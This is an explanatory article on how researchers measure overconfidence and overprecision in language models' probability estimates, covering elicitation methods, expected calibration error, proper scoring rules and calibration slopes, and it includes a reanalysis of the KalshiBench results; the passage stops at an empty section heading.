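# Overconfidence and underestimated variance in the probability estimates of language models

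## What a language model's probability estimate is

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes, for every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. People also ask these chatbots for everyday probabilities, such as the chance that an answer is right, that a team wins on Saturday, or that next month's sales fall between two figures.

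Researchers who compare language models' probability estimates with what turned out to be true often find the estimates too extreme. Events that a model gives a 90% probability happen less than 90% of the time, which is overconfidence. Ranges that should contain the true value 90% of the time contain it less often, which is overprecision, or underestimated variance. On easy questions and in some forecasting, some studies find the opposite error, called hedging, in which probabilities are closer to 50% than the evidence justifies. There is more than one way to get a probability estimate from a model.

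### Three ways to get a number

*On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (Keeling and Street, 2024) uses the example claim that David Fincher directed the film *Fight Club*. A researcher can estimate the probability that a model gives this claim in three ways. The simplest is to ask the model how confident it is. If it writes "75%", that is its stated probability. The second is to follow the claim with "True or False?" and read off the probability that the model's output layer gives to the token "True", which is called a token probability. The third is to ask the model a hundred times who directed the film and count the answers. If 95 of them are "David Fincher", the estimate is near 95%. If 40 are "David Fincher", 35 are "Sofia Coppola" and 25 are "Quentin Tarantino", the estimate is 40%.

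These three estimates measure different things, and they can differ enough that using one instead of another would reverse a study's conclusion.

A token probability applies to a particular piece of text, but the user wants to know about the claim it expresses. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, pointed out that a claim with many possible wordings can get a low probability in each of them, even if the model would nearly always make the claim in some form. Yes/no questions reduce this problem but don't eliminate it, because "Yes", "sure" and "absolutely" still split the probability between them. Keeling and Street see no obvious way to combine, say, 70% on "Yes" with 12% on "probably".

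The text before the answer matters even more. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, took answers that five open models had given on four question-answering datasets and measured the token probabilities of those same answers in different contexts. The average was 0.149 when the answers came right after the bare question and 0.732 when they were in the prompt that had originally produced them. Accuracy was the same in both contexts. With the bare question, the token probability was below accuracy in 18 of the 20 pairings of model and dataset, so the models looked underconfident. With the original prompt, it was above accuracy in all 20. In 8 of the 20, changing the context also reversed whether token probabilities or stated probabilities looked better calibrated.

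Counting answers gets round the wording problem, since a person or a program can group replies that mean the same thing. But the counts depend on settings that the user picks. The main one is temperature, a number T that divides the model's raw scores before they become probabilities. A token with raw score x_k gets the probability

e^(x_k/T) / Σ e^(x_i/T),

where the sum runs over all tokens. Suppose there are just two candidate answers and the favourite, the one with the higher score, leads by 1. At T = 1 the favourite turns up in about 73 samples out of 100, at T = 0.5 in about 88, and at T = 2 in about 62, all from the same model. Keeling and Street suggest that T = 1, with no cutting-off of unlikely tokens, is the least arbitrary choice. Even then, they say, nobody has given a positive reason why the spread of answers should track a degree of belief.

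Training may distort the counts as well. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) told GPT-4o to answer A with probability 70% and B with probability 30%. It answered A in all 200 calls, although it gave 0.70 and 0.30 when asked to describe the distribution. They traced the collapse partly to post-training, the later stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant. In OLMo-2, a model family with a fully public training pipeline, the distance between the requested and the produced distribution (on a scale from 0 to 1) grew at each of these stages, from 0.236 to 0.442. *Failure to Mix* (2025) reports similar behaviour in Gemini 2.5 Pro and seven other models, which tended to jump from one answer to the other as the requested probability rose. These experiments give a reason to expect that counted probabilities are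 inflated, but they don't prove it, because randomising on request is a different task from answering a trivia question.

A count of matching answers only measures how consistently a model repeats itself, and a model can repeat a mistake. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that when at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed, the majority answer was still wrong 48% of the time on a set of very hard science questions. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) tested questions that people often get wrong because of popular misconceptions, and found that the spread among five sampled answers separated right answers from wrong ones only slightly better than chance.

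The remaining estimate is the stated probability, which is the number most users see. It is randomly sampled, so a model that writes "95" on one run might write "80" on another. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) proposes combining two of the methods by averaging over all the digits the model might have written, weighting each by its token probability. This also smooths out the effect of rounding. In one test in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026), 91% of the probabilities from ordinary chat models were multiples of five, compared with 61% from reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer.

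A language model's stated probability looks more like a separate assessment of its answer than a readout of the token probabilities. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) studied Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. They found a signal at the line break just after the answer that shaped the confidence rating the model wrote later. When they copied this signal from a question with a low rating into one with a high rating, the high rating fell, although the question and answer stayed the same. The signal also accounted for variation in the ratings that token probabilities did not explain.

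A language model's probability estimate can vary with how the model is asked for it, at least in small models. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, asked five Qwen2.5 models for their confidence in three formats: a number from 0 to 100, one of five verbal labels, and a choice between answering and passing. No two formats had a rank correlation above 0.25. In the number format, 13,121 of 15,000 replies were 90 or higher. Yet in more than a quarter of those cases, the model passed when given the choice, where a right answer scored +1, a wrong one −2 and a pass 0. At 90% confidence, answering is worth 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 points on average, so passing is inconsistent with the stated confidence. The largest of these models has 7 billion parameters, and bigger ones may well be more consistent.

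Studies disagree about whether stated confidence or token probability is higher. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) found stated confidence 25 to 60 percentage points above token probabilities on the same questions. Michael and colleagues found that, in GPT-4o and two Llama models, token probabilities were usually higher than stated confidence. This is probably partly because their models reasoned in writing first. Once a model has written "therefore the answer should be C", the token "C" is close to certain, regardless of how likely C is to be correct.

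Keeling and Street call the evidence inconclusive on whether a language model has degrees of belief that any of these numbers could reveal. The usefulness of a probability estimate to a doctor or a trading program depends on how often events given that probability occur, which can be checked without settling the question of belief. Lin and colleagues noted that a model could be calibrated simply by imitating a calibrated person. Overconfidence here means a mismatch between estimates and outcomes, and it implies nothing about a state of mind.

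### Calibration, and what it leaves out

Probabilities are calibrated when they agree with frequencies: of the events given 70%, about 70% happen. As a formula, for every probability p that the model uses,

Pr(event happens | model gives p) = p.

Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, describe calibration as a joint property of the forecasts and the events that follow. It therefore takes a set of forecasts to show it. If a model gives a team 70% and the team loses, the loss tells us almost nothing, because a calibrated forecaster's 70% favourites lose three times in ten. (The exceptions are 0% and 100%, which a single contrary event refutes.)

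Calibration also depends on the set of answers used to measure it. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.7 to each of a hundred answers, and gets 90% of the fifty easy ones and 50% of the fifty hard ones right. It is perfectly calibrated over the whole hundred, but it is underconfident by 20 points on the easy half and overconfident by 20 points on the hard half.

Calibration also differs from accuracy. A model that is right 30% of the time and gives every answer a 30% probability is calibrated but usually wrong. As an extreme example, Lin and colleagues found in 2022 that some smaller models were so bad at arithmetic that assigning 0% to every answer would have been reasonably well calibrated.

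Another property is ranking ability, the tendency to give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 means no ranking ability. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence numbers, so stretching or squeezing them without changing their order can make calibration much worse but leaves AUROC the same. The invented example below has three sets of confidence numbers for the same hundred answers, 70 of which are right.

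| Confidence given | Calibrated? | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.7 on all 100 | Yes | 0.50 |
| 0.9 on 60 answers (54 right), 0.4 on the other 40 (16 right) | Yes | 0.79 |
| 0.99 on the same 60, 0.8 on the same 40 | No: the average is 0.91 and accuracy is 0.70 | 0.79 |

The estimate in the first row is always the base rate, the overall frequency of right answers, so it is perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding which answers to trust. The second row is just as well calibrated but far more informative because it is sharper. Gneiting and colleagues define sharpness as the concentration of the forecasts, regardless of what happens. The third row is sharper than the first but less well calibrated. They advise making forecasts as sharp as possible subject to calibration.

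A simulation of a weather service draws a number each day from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, then draws the day's outcome from a second bell curve, also with variance 1, centred on that number. The ideal forecaster sees the number and issues the second curve as the forecast. The "climatological" forecaster ignores the number and issues the same curve every day, with mean 0 and variance 2. Over 10,000 days, a standard calibration check does not distinguish between the two forecasters.

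Ghosh and colleagues compared two measures of confidence on 842 questions, of which the models got 28% right. One was the confidence labels the models stated, which the researchers converted to probabilities and recalibrated. The other was agreement among ten sampled answers. Stated confidence had the smaller average gap from accuracy, 0.037 against 0.070, largely because it stayed near the base rate. In nine of the ten pairings of model and dataset, it never rose above 50%. Agreement among samples was about twice as good at separating right answers from wrong ones, so choosing a measure by calibration gap alone would have meant choosing the less useful one.

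### When the two faults are one

For a yes/no event, overconfidence and underestimated variance are the same error, because the event's probability p determines its variance. If the event is scored 1 when it happens and 0 when it doesn't, the mean score is p. Squaring 1 or 0 doesn't change it, so the mean of the squared score is also p, and the variance is p − p² = p(1 − p).

Suppose the more likely of two outcomes has a right probability of 0.7, but a model states 0.9. The model's estimate implies a variance of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, less than half the correct figure of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Giving the less likely outcome 0.1 instead of 0.3 is the same mistake, because it leaves 0.9 for the other outcome. A hedged estimate of 0.6 instead of 0.7 raises the implied variance to 0.24.

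The variance of a yes-or-no outcome depends on how far its probability is from 50%, but not on which side. A model that states 0.3 when the right probability is 0.7 therefore gets the variance exactly right, even though its forecast is badly wrong because it favours the wrong outcome.

If a model assigns a probability of 0.9 to each of 100 independent events whose true probability is 0.7, its estimates imply a mean of 90 successes with a standard deviation of 3. The true mean is 70, with a standard deviation of 4.6. The model understates the spread, but its larger error is overestimating the mean by 20.

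When a model estimates a quantity, it can get the centre of the distribution right and the spread wrong, or vice versa. Suppose next month's sales follow a bell curve centred on 100 with a standard deviation of 20, and a model gets the centre right but puts the standard deviation at 10. Its best guess is as good as possible, but its 90% range runs from about 84 to 116 and will contain the true figure only about 59% of the time. This error is called overprecision, and it can't be detected from the best guess alone.

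Underestimating the variance of a quantity can also make a model overconfident when it answers a yes/no question about that quantity. For example, the model's curve for sales differs from the true curve only in being narrower, but it puts the probability that sales will top 90 at 0.84 instead of 0.69.

### Three meanings of overconfidence

Moore and Healy (2008), in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, found that psychologists had similarly been using "overconfidence" for three different things. Overestimation is thinking you did better than you did, as when a student believes she got five questions right on a ten-question quiz but got three. Overplacement is wrongly thinking you did better than others, as when a student guesses that her score was the best in the class but half the class beat her. Overprecision is being too sure of what you believe. If a hundred students are each at least 90%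 sure that they scored below five, about ten at most should be wrong, so if twenty of them scored above five, they were too sure.

Most studies of language models collect an estimate of how likely each answer is to be correct. That estimate cannot separate overestimation from overprecision, and Moore and Healy explain why with an old quiz item that asks whether absinthe is a liqueur or a precious stone. Someone who answers "liqueur" and is too sure of it has overestimated the chance of having got the item right, and is also too certain of a fact about absinthe. Separating the two errors would require that someone could be too sure of having done badly. But with two options, being too sure that "precious stone" was the wrong answer is the same as being too sure that absinthe is a liqueur. This also follows from the variance identity, because the respondent gives only one number, which fixes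 both the centre and the spread.

Michael and colleagues acknowledge that their questions to language models have this defect, and suggest asking about a whole test instead. A model could answer a hundred questions, estimate how many it got right, and give a 90% range for its score. Researchers could then measure the two errors separately. If, over many such tests, the model's estimates tended to be too low and its ranges missed the true score far more than one time in ten, it would be both underestimating itself and overprecise.

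## How miscalibration is measured

To measure calibration, a researcher needs a list of probabilities p₁, …, p_N and a list of outcomes y₁, …, y_N, where yᵢ is 1 if the event happened (or the answer was right) and 0 if not. Several measures compare the two lists, and a model can do well on one and badly on another. When a model gives ranges for quantities, researchers need other measures, such as coverage, which is the share of ranges that contain the true value.

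### Reliability diagrams and expected calibration error

A reliability diagram groups forecasts by probability into bins, usually ten bins of width 0.1, and plots how often the events in each bin happened against their average forecast probability. A calibrated forecaster's points lie near the diagonal. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) includes a reliability diagram for a small forecasting model. The points are close to the diagonal for probabilities under 0.5 but fall well below it for higher ones. Events that the model gave a probability of 0.93 happened 70% of the time, and those it gave 0.75 happened only 44% of the time.

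The expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number, the average distance from the diagonal, with each bin weighted by the number of forecasts in it:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b/N) × |average probability in bin b − frequency in bin b|.

For example, in August 2026, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling, and state a probability for each (*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, 2026). Of these, 87 were clearly stated and still open, and the model settled nine of the 87.

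| Stated probability | Problems | Average stated | Share settled | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.50–0.59 | 42 | 0.525 | 0.048 | 0.477 |
| 0.60–0.69 | 19 | 0.621 | 0.053 | 0.568 |
| 0.70–0.79 | 17 | 0.724 | 0.176 | 0.548 |
| 0.80–0.89 | 8 | 0.825 | 0.375 | 0.450 |
| 0.90–0.99 | 1 | 0.900 | 0.000 | 0.900 |

The ECE is (42 × 0.477 + 19 × 0.568 + 17 × 0.548 + 8 × 0.450 + 1 × 0.900)/87 = 0.513. Some of this error is probably a selection effect. The model kept only problems that it rated at 50% or higher, and selecting the highest of many noisy estimates tends to favor overestimates.

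ECE ignores direction, so an underconfident model and an overconfident one can get the same ECE. The simplest remedy is the signed gap, which is mean confidence minus accuracy. For the conjectures it is 0.617 − 0.103 = 0.514, almost the same as the ECE, because confidence exceeds accuracy in every band. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions and found that Claude Opus 4.6 had a negative signed gap on all four types of question, meaning it was underconfident.

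Errors in opposite directions cancel out in the signed gap. If a model is 10 points overconfident on half its answers and 10 points underconfident on the other half, its signed gap is zero, but its ECE can be 0.10. *V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by averaging overconfident and underconfident errors separately. The two parts add up to the total calibration error.

To measure overconfidence in yes/no forecasts, a researcher first has to convert each probability p into the model's confidence in the outcome it considers more likely, which is the larger of p and 1 − p. Otherwise, errors in opposite directions can cancel out. Suppose a model gives 95% to events that happen 80% of the time, and 5% to an equal number of events that happen 20% of the time. Its average probability is 50% and half the events happen, so the difference is zero. After the conversion, its average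 confidence is 95% and the outcomes it considers more likely happen 80% of the time, so it is 15 points overconfident.

ECE also depends on the choice of bins, and language models' tendency to give round numbers makes it more sensitive to that choice. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) found that each of six models gave its three most common confidence values in 78% to 92% of its replies. They also calculated ECE in three ways from the same set of GPT-5.2's answers and stated confidences on MMLU, a standard multiple-choice test. It was 0.082 with ten bins, 0.102 with twenty, and 0.051 with ten bins that each held an equal number of answers.

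Wide bins can also conceal errors, as *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) points out. Suppose a model states 91% confidence on half of its answers and 99% on the other half, but gets 99% of the first half and 91% of the second half right. Its confidence is off by 8 points in each half. In a single bin from 90% to 100%, the average confidence and the accuracy are both 95%, so the measured gap is zero.

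Narrow bins have the opposite problem, because each one holds few forecasts and chance moves its frequency away from the true one. ECE takes the absolute value of every gap, so these chance errors add up instead of cancelling. A perfectly calibrated model that spread 300 forecasts evenly over ten bins would have an expected ECE of about 0.06, and even with 1,200 forecasts it would be about 0.03. *The Confidence Trap* (2026) shows the effect on real data. The average ECE was 0.263 in random subsets of 50 questions and 0.240 in subsets of 500, and the standard deviation fell from 0.038 to 0.008. (The last figure is flattering, because the subsets came from only 771 questions and overlapped heavily.)

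Some methods avoid choosing bins by hand. *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (2020) derives the bins from the data by merging neighbouring forecasts wherever the event's frequency would otherwise fall as the forecast rises. Berta and colleagues instead fit a correction to the probabilities on part of the data, then measure how much it improves the score on the rest. If the correction is poor, the average estimate is too low, never too high. In tests on yes/no data with a known calibration error, versions of their method overestimated the error in 13% to 34% of trials, compared with 69% to 98% for most methods that fitted and measured on the same data.

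### The Brier score and the log score

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between probability and outcome:

Brier = (1/N) Σ (p_i − y_i)².

Lower is better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always answers 50% scores 0.25. There are no bins to choose. If an event's true chance is p and a model states q, the expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The first term on the right is the variance of the event, which the forecaster cannot reduce. The second is the penalty for misstating the probability. It is zero only when q = p, so a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting what it believes. A score with this property is called a proper scoring rule.

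If a model assigns a probability of 0.9 to an event whose true chance is 0.7, its expected Brier score is 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25. A forecast of 0.7 would have an expected score of 0.21. Always forecasting 0.5, which requires no knowledge of the event, also gives an expected score of 0.25, so the model's overconfidence cancels the whole benefit of knowing which outcome was more likely.

A Brier score mixes calibration with other things. *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition* (2026) sets out the usual way to separate them:

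Brier = uncertainty − resolution + reliability.

Write f for the frequency of the event among forecasts that share the same p. Uncertainty is the variance of the outcomes, which depends only on the questions. Resolution is the variance of f, which is large when the forecasts separate likely events from unlikely ones. Reliability is the average of (p − f)², so, despite the name, a high value is bad. The three invented sets of confidence numbers from the previous section, for a hundred answers of which 70 are right, come out like this:

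| Confidence given | Uncertainty | Resolution | Reliability | Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.7 on all 100 | 0.21 | 0 | 0 | 0.21 |
| 0.9 on 60 answers, 0.4 on the other 40 | 0.21 | 0.06 | 0 | 0.15 |
| 0.99 on the same 60, 0.8 on the same 40 | 0.21 | 0.06 | 0.069 | 0.219 |

The overconfident forecaster in the last row has as much information as the forecaster in the row above, but scores slightly worse than a forecaster who knows only the base rate.

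ChatGPT's probabilities for the conjectures have the same fault to a much greater degree. Khaitan and colleagues report a Brier score of 0.351. The five bands in their table give an uncertainty of 0.093, a resolution of 0.010 and a reliability of 0.267, which combine to a score of 0.350. About three quarters of the score is therefore miscalibration. The model's probabilities did partly separate the problems it could settle from those it couldn't (its AUROC was 0.714), but this lowered the score by only 0.010.

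Because of this mixing, it is a mistake to read a low Brier score as good calibration. ffrench-Constant and colleagues call Claude Opus 4.6 the best-calibrated of their models because it had the lowest Brier score, 0.103, but a model can also get a low score by knowing more of the answers. Nor are scores comparable across question sets. Random guessing with a stated confidence of 25% scores 0.1875 on four-option questions, while 50% on every yes/no question scores 0.25. The Brier skill score adjusts for this by comparing a model with a forecaster who always states the base rate:

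skill = 1 − Brier / [base rate × (1 − base rate)].

A score of zero means the forecasts did no better than always predicting the base rate, and a negative score means they did worse. The comparison is slightly unfair because nobody knows the exact base rate until the questions have resolved.

The other common proper scoring rule is the log score. In the form where lower is better, it is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened. For the event with a true chance of 0.7, the honest forecaster expects −0.7 ln 0.7 − 0.3 ln 0.3 = 0.611, and the model that states 0.9 expects −0.7 ln 0.9 − 0.3 ln 0.1 = 0.765. The penalty is the difference, 0.154. In general it equals

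p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)),

which is known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

The overconfident model here does worse on the log score than a model that always states 0.5, which scores 0.693, though the two tie on the Brier score. The difference between the two scoring rules grows quickly as the stated probability approaches 0 or 1. If the model had stated 0.99, its Brier penalty would have been 0.084 and its log penalty 0.778, and if it had stated 1, its log penalty would have been infinite.

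The log score is very sensitive to confident mistakes, which matter most in some uses, such as betting, but this sensitivity makes it awkward for small tests. The blogger accelxr, in *Automated Oracle*, notes that one mistake at 99% can dominate the score. The penalty for such a mistake is 4.6, as much as the total for 44 correct forecasts at 90%. Language models often state probabilities above 99%. Dai and Wang found that Gemini 3.1 Pro stated exactly 100 in 68% of its replies, and was right in only 79% of those. Its log score would be infinite unless the researcher capped its probabilities at, say, 99%, and then the result would depend heavily on the cap.

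### The calibration slope

Neither score shows whether a model's probabilities are too extreme or too cautious. The calibration slope does. It comes from a logistic regression of the outcomes on the stated log-odds:

ln(P/(1 − P)) = a + b × ln(p/(1 − p)),

where p is the stated probability and P is the fitted chance of the event. A calibrated forecaster has an intercept a of 0 and a slope b of 1. A slope below 1 means that the probabilities are too extreme, and one above 1 means that they are hedged.

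For example, suppose the intercept a is 0 and the slope b is 0.5. A stated 90% means odds of 9 to 1. Halving the log-odds takes the square root of the odds, which gives 3 to 1, so events at a stated 90% happen 75% of the time. Events at a stated 10% happen 25% of the time. A forecaster who says 90% for events that happen 70% of the time, and 10% for events that happen 30% of the time, has a slope of 0.39.

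The intercept picks up a different fault. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) calls the error in the slope over-extremity and the error in the intercept over-prediction, a tendency to put probabilities too high across the whole range. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026), which applies the method to prediction markets, cautions that the slope is clearest as a sign of overconfidence when the intercept is near zero. The conjectures show why. A regression on the five bands gives a slope of about 1.5, which on its own would suggest hedging, although every band was overconfident. The intercept is about −3.1, and that is where the overconfidence appears. (With only nine successes, the slope is also uncertain by more than 1 in either direction.)

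The slope can reveal faults that ECE misses. In *Does a Structural Model Add Anything to the Closing Price?* (2026), a statistical model of Italian football and the betting market had nearly the same ECE, but for home wins the model's slope was 0.995 and the market's was 1.103, which means the market was slightly hedged. A forecast that used only base rates was almost perfectly calibrated in the same comparison but had a slope of 0.191. That slope doesn't mean the forecast was overconfident, because a forecast that barely varies leaves the regression almost nothing to fit.

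The slope also comes from fitting a straight line on the log-odds scale, so opposite bends in the reliability curve can average out. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019) warn in *Calibration*, a guide for medical researchers, that a slope near 1 and an intercept near 0 therefore don't guarantee that the curve is close to the diagonal.

### KalshiBench and the meaning of a number

All of these measures assume that the researcher knows which event each number refers to. In a well-known result from December 2025, several models' numbers probably referred to different events than the researchers assumed.

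*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) introduced KalshiBench, a test that uses questions from Kalshi, an American exchange where people trade contracts on future events. Nel gave five models 300 yes/no questions that had resolved after the models' training data ended, and reported that all five were overconfident. GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning did worst, with an ECE of 0.395. In the 90% to 100% confidence bin, its average confidence was 95.9% but its reported accuracy was only 33.7%.

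The prompt asked each model to answer "yes" or "no", and then to give its confidence that the correct answer was "yes" as a number from 0 to 100. A model that answers "no" and is 90% sure should therefore write 10. But the prompt also told the model to be calibrated, meaning that if it was 70% confident it should be correct about 70% of the time. This definition refers to confidence in the model's own answer, so a model following it would write 90 instead.

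GPT-5.2 seems to have followed the second reading. According to Nel's table of right and wrong answers, it answered "no" on 231 questions (78 + 153) and "yes" on 69. Only 1 of its 300 numbers was below 50%, so at least 230 of its "no" answers came with a number of 50% or more. If those numbers were probabilities of "yes", they would contradict the model's answers on more than three quarters of the questions.

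The outcomes also suggest that GPT-5.2 mostly answered "no" and that its numbers measured how sure it was of its answer. As the numbers rose from the 70s to the 80s to the 90s, the share of questions that resolved "yes" fell from 49% to 39% to 34%. This decline would be very strange if the numbers were probabilities of "yes".

The published "accuracy" in each bin is the share of questions that resolved "yes". Multiplying this share by the number of questions in each bin and adding the results gives 0 + 18 + 24 + 20 + 24 + 35 = 121, the number of "yes" outcomes, whereas GPT-5.2 got 43 + 153 = 196 questions right.

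A separate table in the paper gives the error rate of the models' actual answers. When GPT-5.2's confidence was above 90%, 27.7% of its answers were wrong, so 72.3% were right. Its overconfidence there was about 95.9 − 72.3 = 23.6 points, not 62. (The two groups may differ by a few questions, because the bin includes numbers of exactly 90% and the error rate does not.)

GPT-5.2's overall figures are also smaller. Its average confidence was 80.1% and its accuracy was 65.3%, so it was overconfident by 14.8 points. Its Brier score is about 0.25, rather than the published 0.433. If c is the confidence and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the score is the mean of c², minus twice the mean of c × y, plus the mean of y. Using Nel's tables, this is roughly 0.663 − 2 × 0.535 + 0.653 = 0.246. Always stating the base rate would have scored 0.24, so GPT-5.2 did about as well as that, whereas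 the published score would make it far worse.

This is an inference from the paper's totals, and only the individual replies could confirm it. In January 2026 the paper's public record still listed only Nel's original version, dated 17 December 2025, which doesn't discuss the problem.

Other models seem to have mixed the two readings. The table below compares the number of "no" answers with the number of probabilities below 50%, which should be about equal if a model followed the instruction. The last column is average confidence (the larger of p and 1 − p) minus the accuracy of the answers. This measure works under either reading, as long as a model's confidence in its answer is at least 50%.

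| Model | "No" answers | Numbers below 50% | Published ECE | Confidence minus accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 191 | 177 | 0.120 | 4.5 points |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 204 | 42 | 0.284 | 9.4 points |
| Kimi-K2 | 211 | 70 | 0.298 | 12.3 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 231 | 1 | 0.395 | 14.8 points |
| Qwen3-235B | 228 | 117 | 0.297 | 16.0 points |

Nel's finding that all five models are overconfident still holds, but most of the gaps are much smaller than published, and GPT-5.2 is no longer the worst. The three models with extended reasoning still have the largest gaps, but it is hard to attribute this to reasoning with only five models, each from a different company.

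Claude Opus 4.5's stated probabilities fit the intended reading but are still too extreme at both ends. In its lowest bin, the average stated probability was 5.4%, but 7 of the 36 events (19.4%) happened. In its highest bin, the average was 94.6%, but only 14 of 20 (70%) happened. Chance is unlikely to explain either gap. A calibrated model would do this badly in the lowest bin about three times in a thousand.

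A logistic regression on Claude's ten bins gives a slope of about 0.48, with a 95% interval from roughly 0.31 to 0.65, and an intercept of about −0.28. On that fit, events that Claude puts at 90% happen about 68% of the time, and those it puts at 10% happen about 21% of the time. The slope is better evidence of overconfidence than Claude's ECE of 0.120, because a perfectly calibrated model that gave the same 300 probabilities would have an expected ECE of about 0.06.

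Researchers can avoid the problem by asking separately for the probability of each outcome and the model's overall confidence in its forecast. *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026) did this for home wins, draws and away wins. The probabilities showed no consistent bias. The overall confidence was not a calibrated probability, but it was still informative, since the result the models rated most likely occurred 49.8% of the time in the lowest-confidence group and 73.1% in the highest. In a yes/no test, a simpler precaution is to count how often the model's answer conflicts with the number it gives.

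### How many questions are enough

The number of resolved questions limits how small a gap a study can find. Suppose a model always states confidence c but its true accuracy is a. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference with the usual 5% significance test, a researcher needs about

n = [(1.96 √(c(1 − c)) + 0.84 √(a(1 − a))) / (c − a)]²

questions. For overconfidence of 5 and 10 points, this gives:

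| Stated confidence | Questions to detect a 5-point gap | Questions to detect a 10-point gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | about 320 | about 90 |
| 80% | about 530 | about 140 |
| 70% | about 680 | about 170 |

Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of questions. High confidence needs fewer because the outcomes should vary less if the model is right.

These figures apply to a single confidence level or to the average over a whole test, and a reliability diagram needs far more questions. Detecting a 10-point gap in every one of ten bins would take about 1,400, and they would have to fall into the bins in the right proportions. Van Calster and colleagues mention a suggested minimum of 200 events and 200 non-events for a reliability curve, and consider it defensible to report only the slope and intercept for smaller samples. KalshiBench had 121 events and 179 non-events, which is below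 both minimums.

With 300 questions and an accuracy of about 65%, the 95% margin of error on the average gap is about 5.4 points, so GPT-5.2's gap of 14.8 points is statistically significant but Claude's gap of 4.5 points is not. Claude's slope is still clearly below 1, because the regression also uses how outcomes vary with the stated probability. The 87 conjectures were enough to establish a gap of 51 points, since the 95% interval for the share that ChatGPT settled ran from 5.5% to 18.5%, far below the stated 61.7%.

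All of this assumes that the questions are independent, and they often aren't. Asking the same questions again doesn't help much. ffrench-Constant and colleagues ran each model three times, which gave 600 replies per model but still only 200 questions. Related questions also add less information than independent ones. Among the conjectures, one argument settled two linked problems and another settled three. If questions come in groups of m, and r is the correlation between the errors within a group, a study needs 1 + (m − 1)r times as many questions as it would if they were independent. For groups of five with a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 2.2, so detecting a 5-point gap at 90% confidence would take about 700 questions instead of 320.

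## Overconfidence in the model's favoured answer

Overconfidence is clearest on questions whose correct probability is easy to calculate. In *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts*, Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues (2024) gave language models unfinished sentences about random draws and measured the token probabilities of the next word. In one sentence, someone reaches blindly into a bag of 98 blue marbles and 99 red ones and takes out a marble, whose colour is the missing word. The probability of "red" should be just over 50%, but GPT-4o gave it 99.7%.

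### What the marble test measures

This example is extreme, but all twelve chat models that Lovering and colleagues tested put too much probability on one colour, on average. The tests used 165,000 sentences about coloured objects, with varying numbers, colours and order. The prompts included instructions to match the probabilities to the numbers, but a rule that always gave 70% to the more numerous colour came closer to the right probabilities than any of the models.

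The model's favoured colour wasn't always the likelier one. Given 51 purple objects and 98 white ones, GPT-4o-mini assigned a probability of 99.8% to purple, apparently because purple was mentioned first. GPT-4o did much better on the same sentence, assigning 75.5% to white when the correct probability was 65.8%.

Newer models show the same fault in different forms. *Language Models Struggle With Numeric Calibration* (2025), a follow-up from Kensho, where Lovering works, tested several later models, including GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 with reasoning switched off, on 10,000 new examples each. GPT-5.2 always chose the more numerous colour, and GPT-4.1-mini almost always chose the colour that came first.

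These results could mean that GPT-4o overestimates the probability of red, or only that the prompt asked for a single word and "red" was the best one. A person who had to bet on one colour would also say "red" every time, even knowing that the draw was nearly a coin toss.

The evidence favours the forced-choice explanation. When Jang and colleagues swapped the two probabilities in their 70/30 test, GPT-4o switched from always answering A to always answering B, so it was using the probabilities to choose a single answer. They also compared ten ways of asking about five distributions. When GPT-4o described the whole distribution, its average distance from the target was 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. When it gave one answer at a time, the average distance was at least 0.43, however they worded the request. *Flipping Against All Odds* (2025) describes the same gap for coins and dice.

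Raising the temperature doesn't solve the problem. In some of Jang and colleagues' tasks, the raw score of the model's favoured answer was more than 14 above that of the second-ranked answer. Turning a gap of 14 into a 70/30 split would require a temperature of about 17, but OpenAI's maximum is 2.

People are bad at randomising too. Lovering and colleagues had ten volunteers play a heads-or-tails game in which the best strategy is to choose at random. Only 7% of the volunteers' sequences passed a test of randomness, compared with 19% to 43% for three GPT models.

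The marble test is therefore a good reason not to read token probabilities as estimates, but it is weak evidence that models misjudge chances. To find out whether they do, researchers need to ask them for a probability.

### Eleven models on six tests

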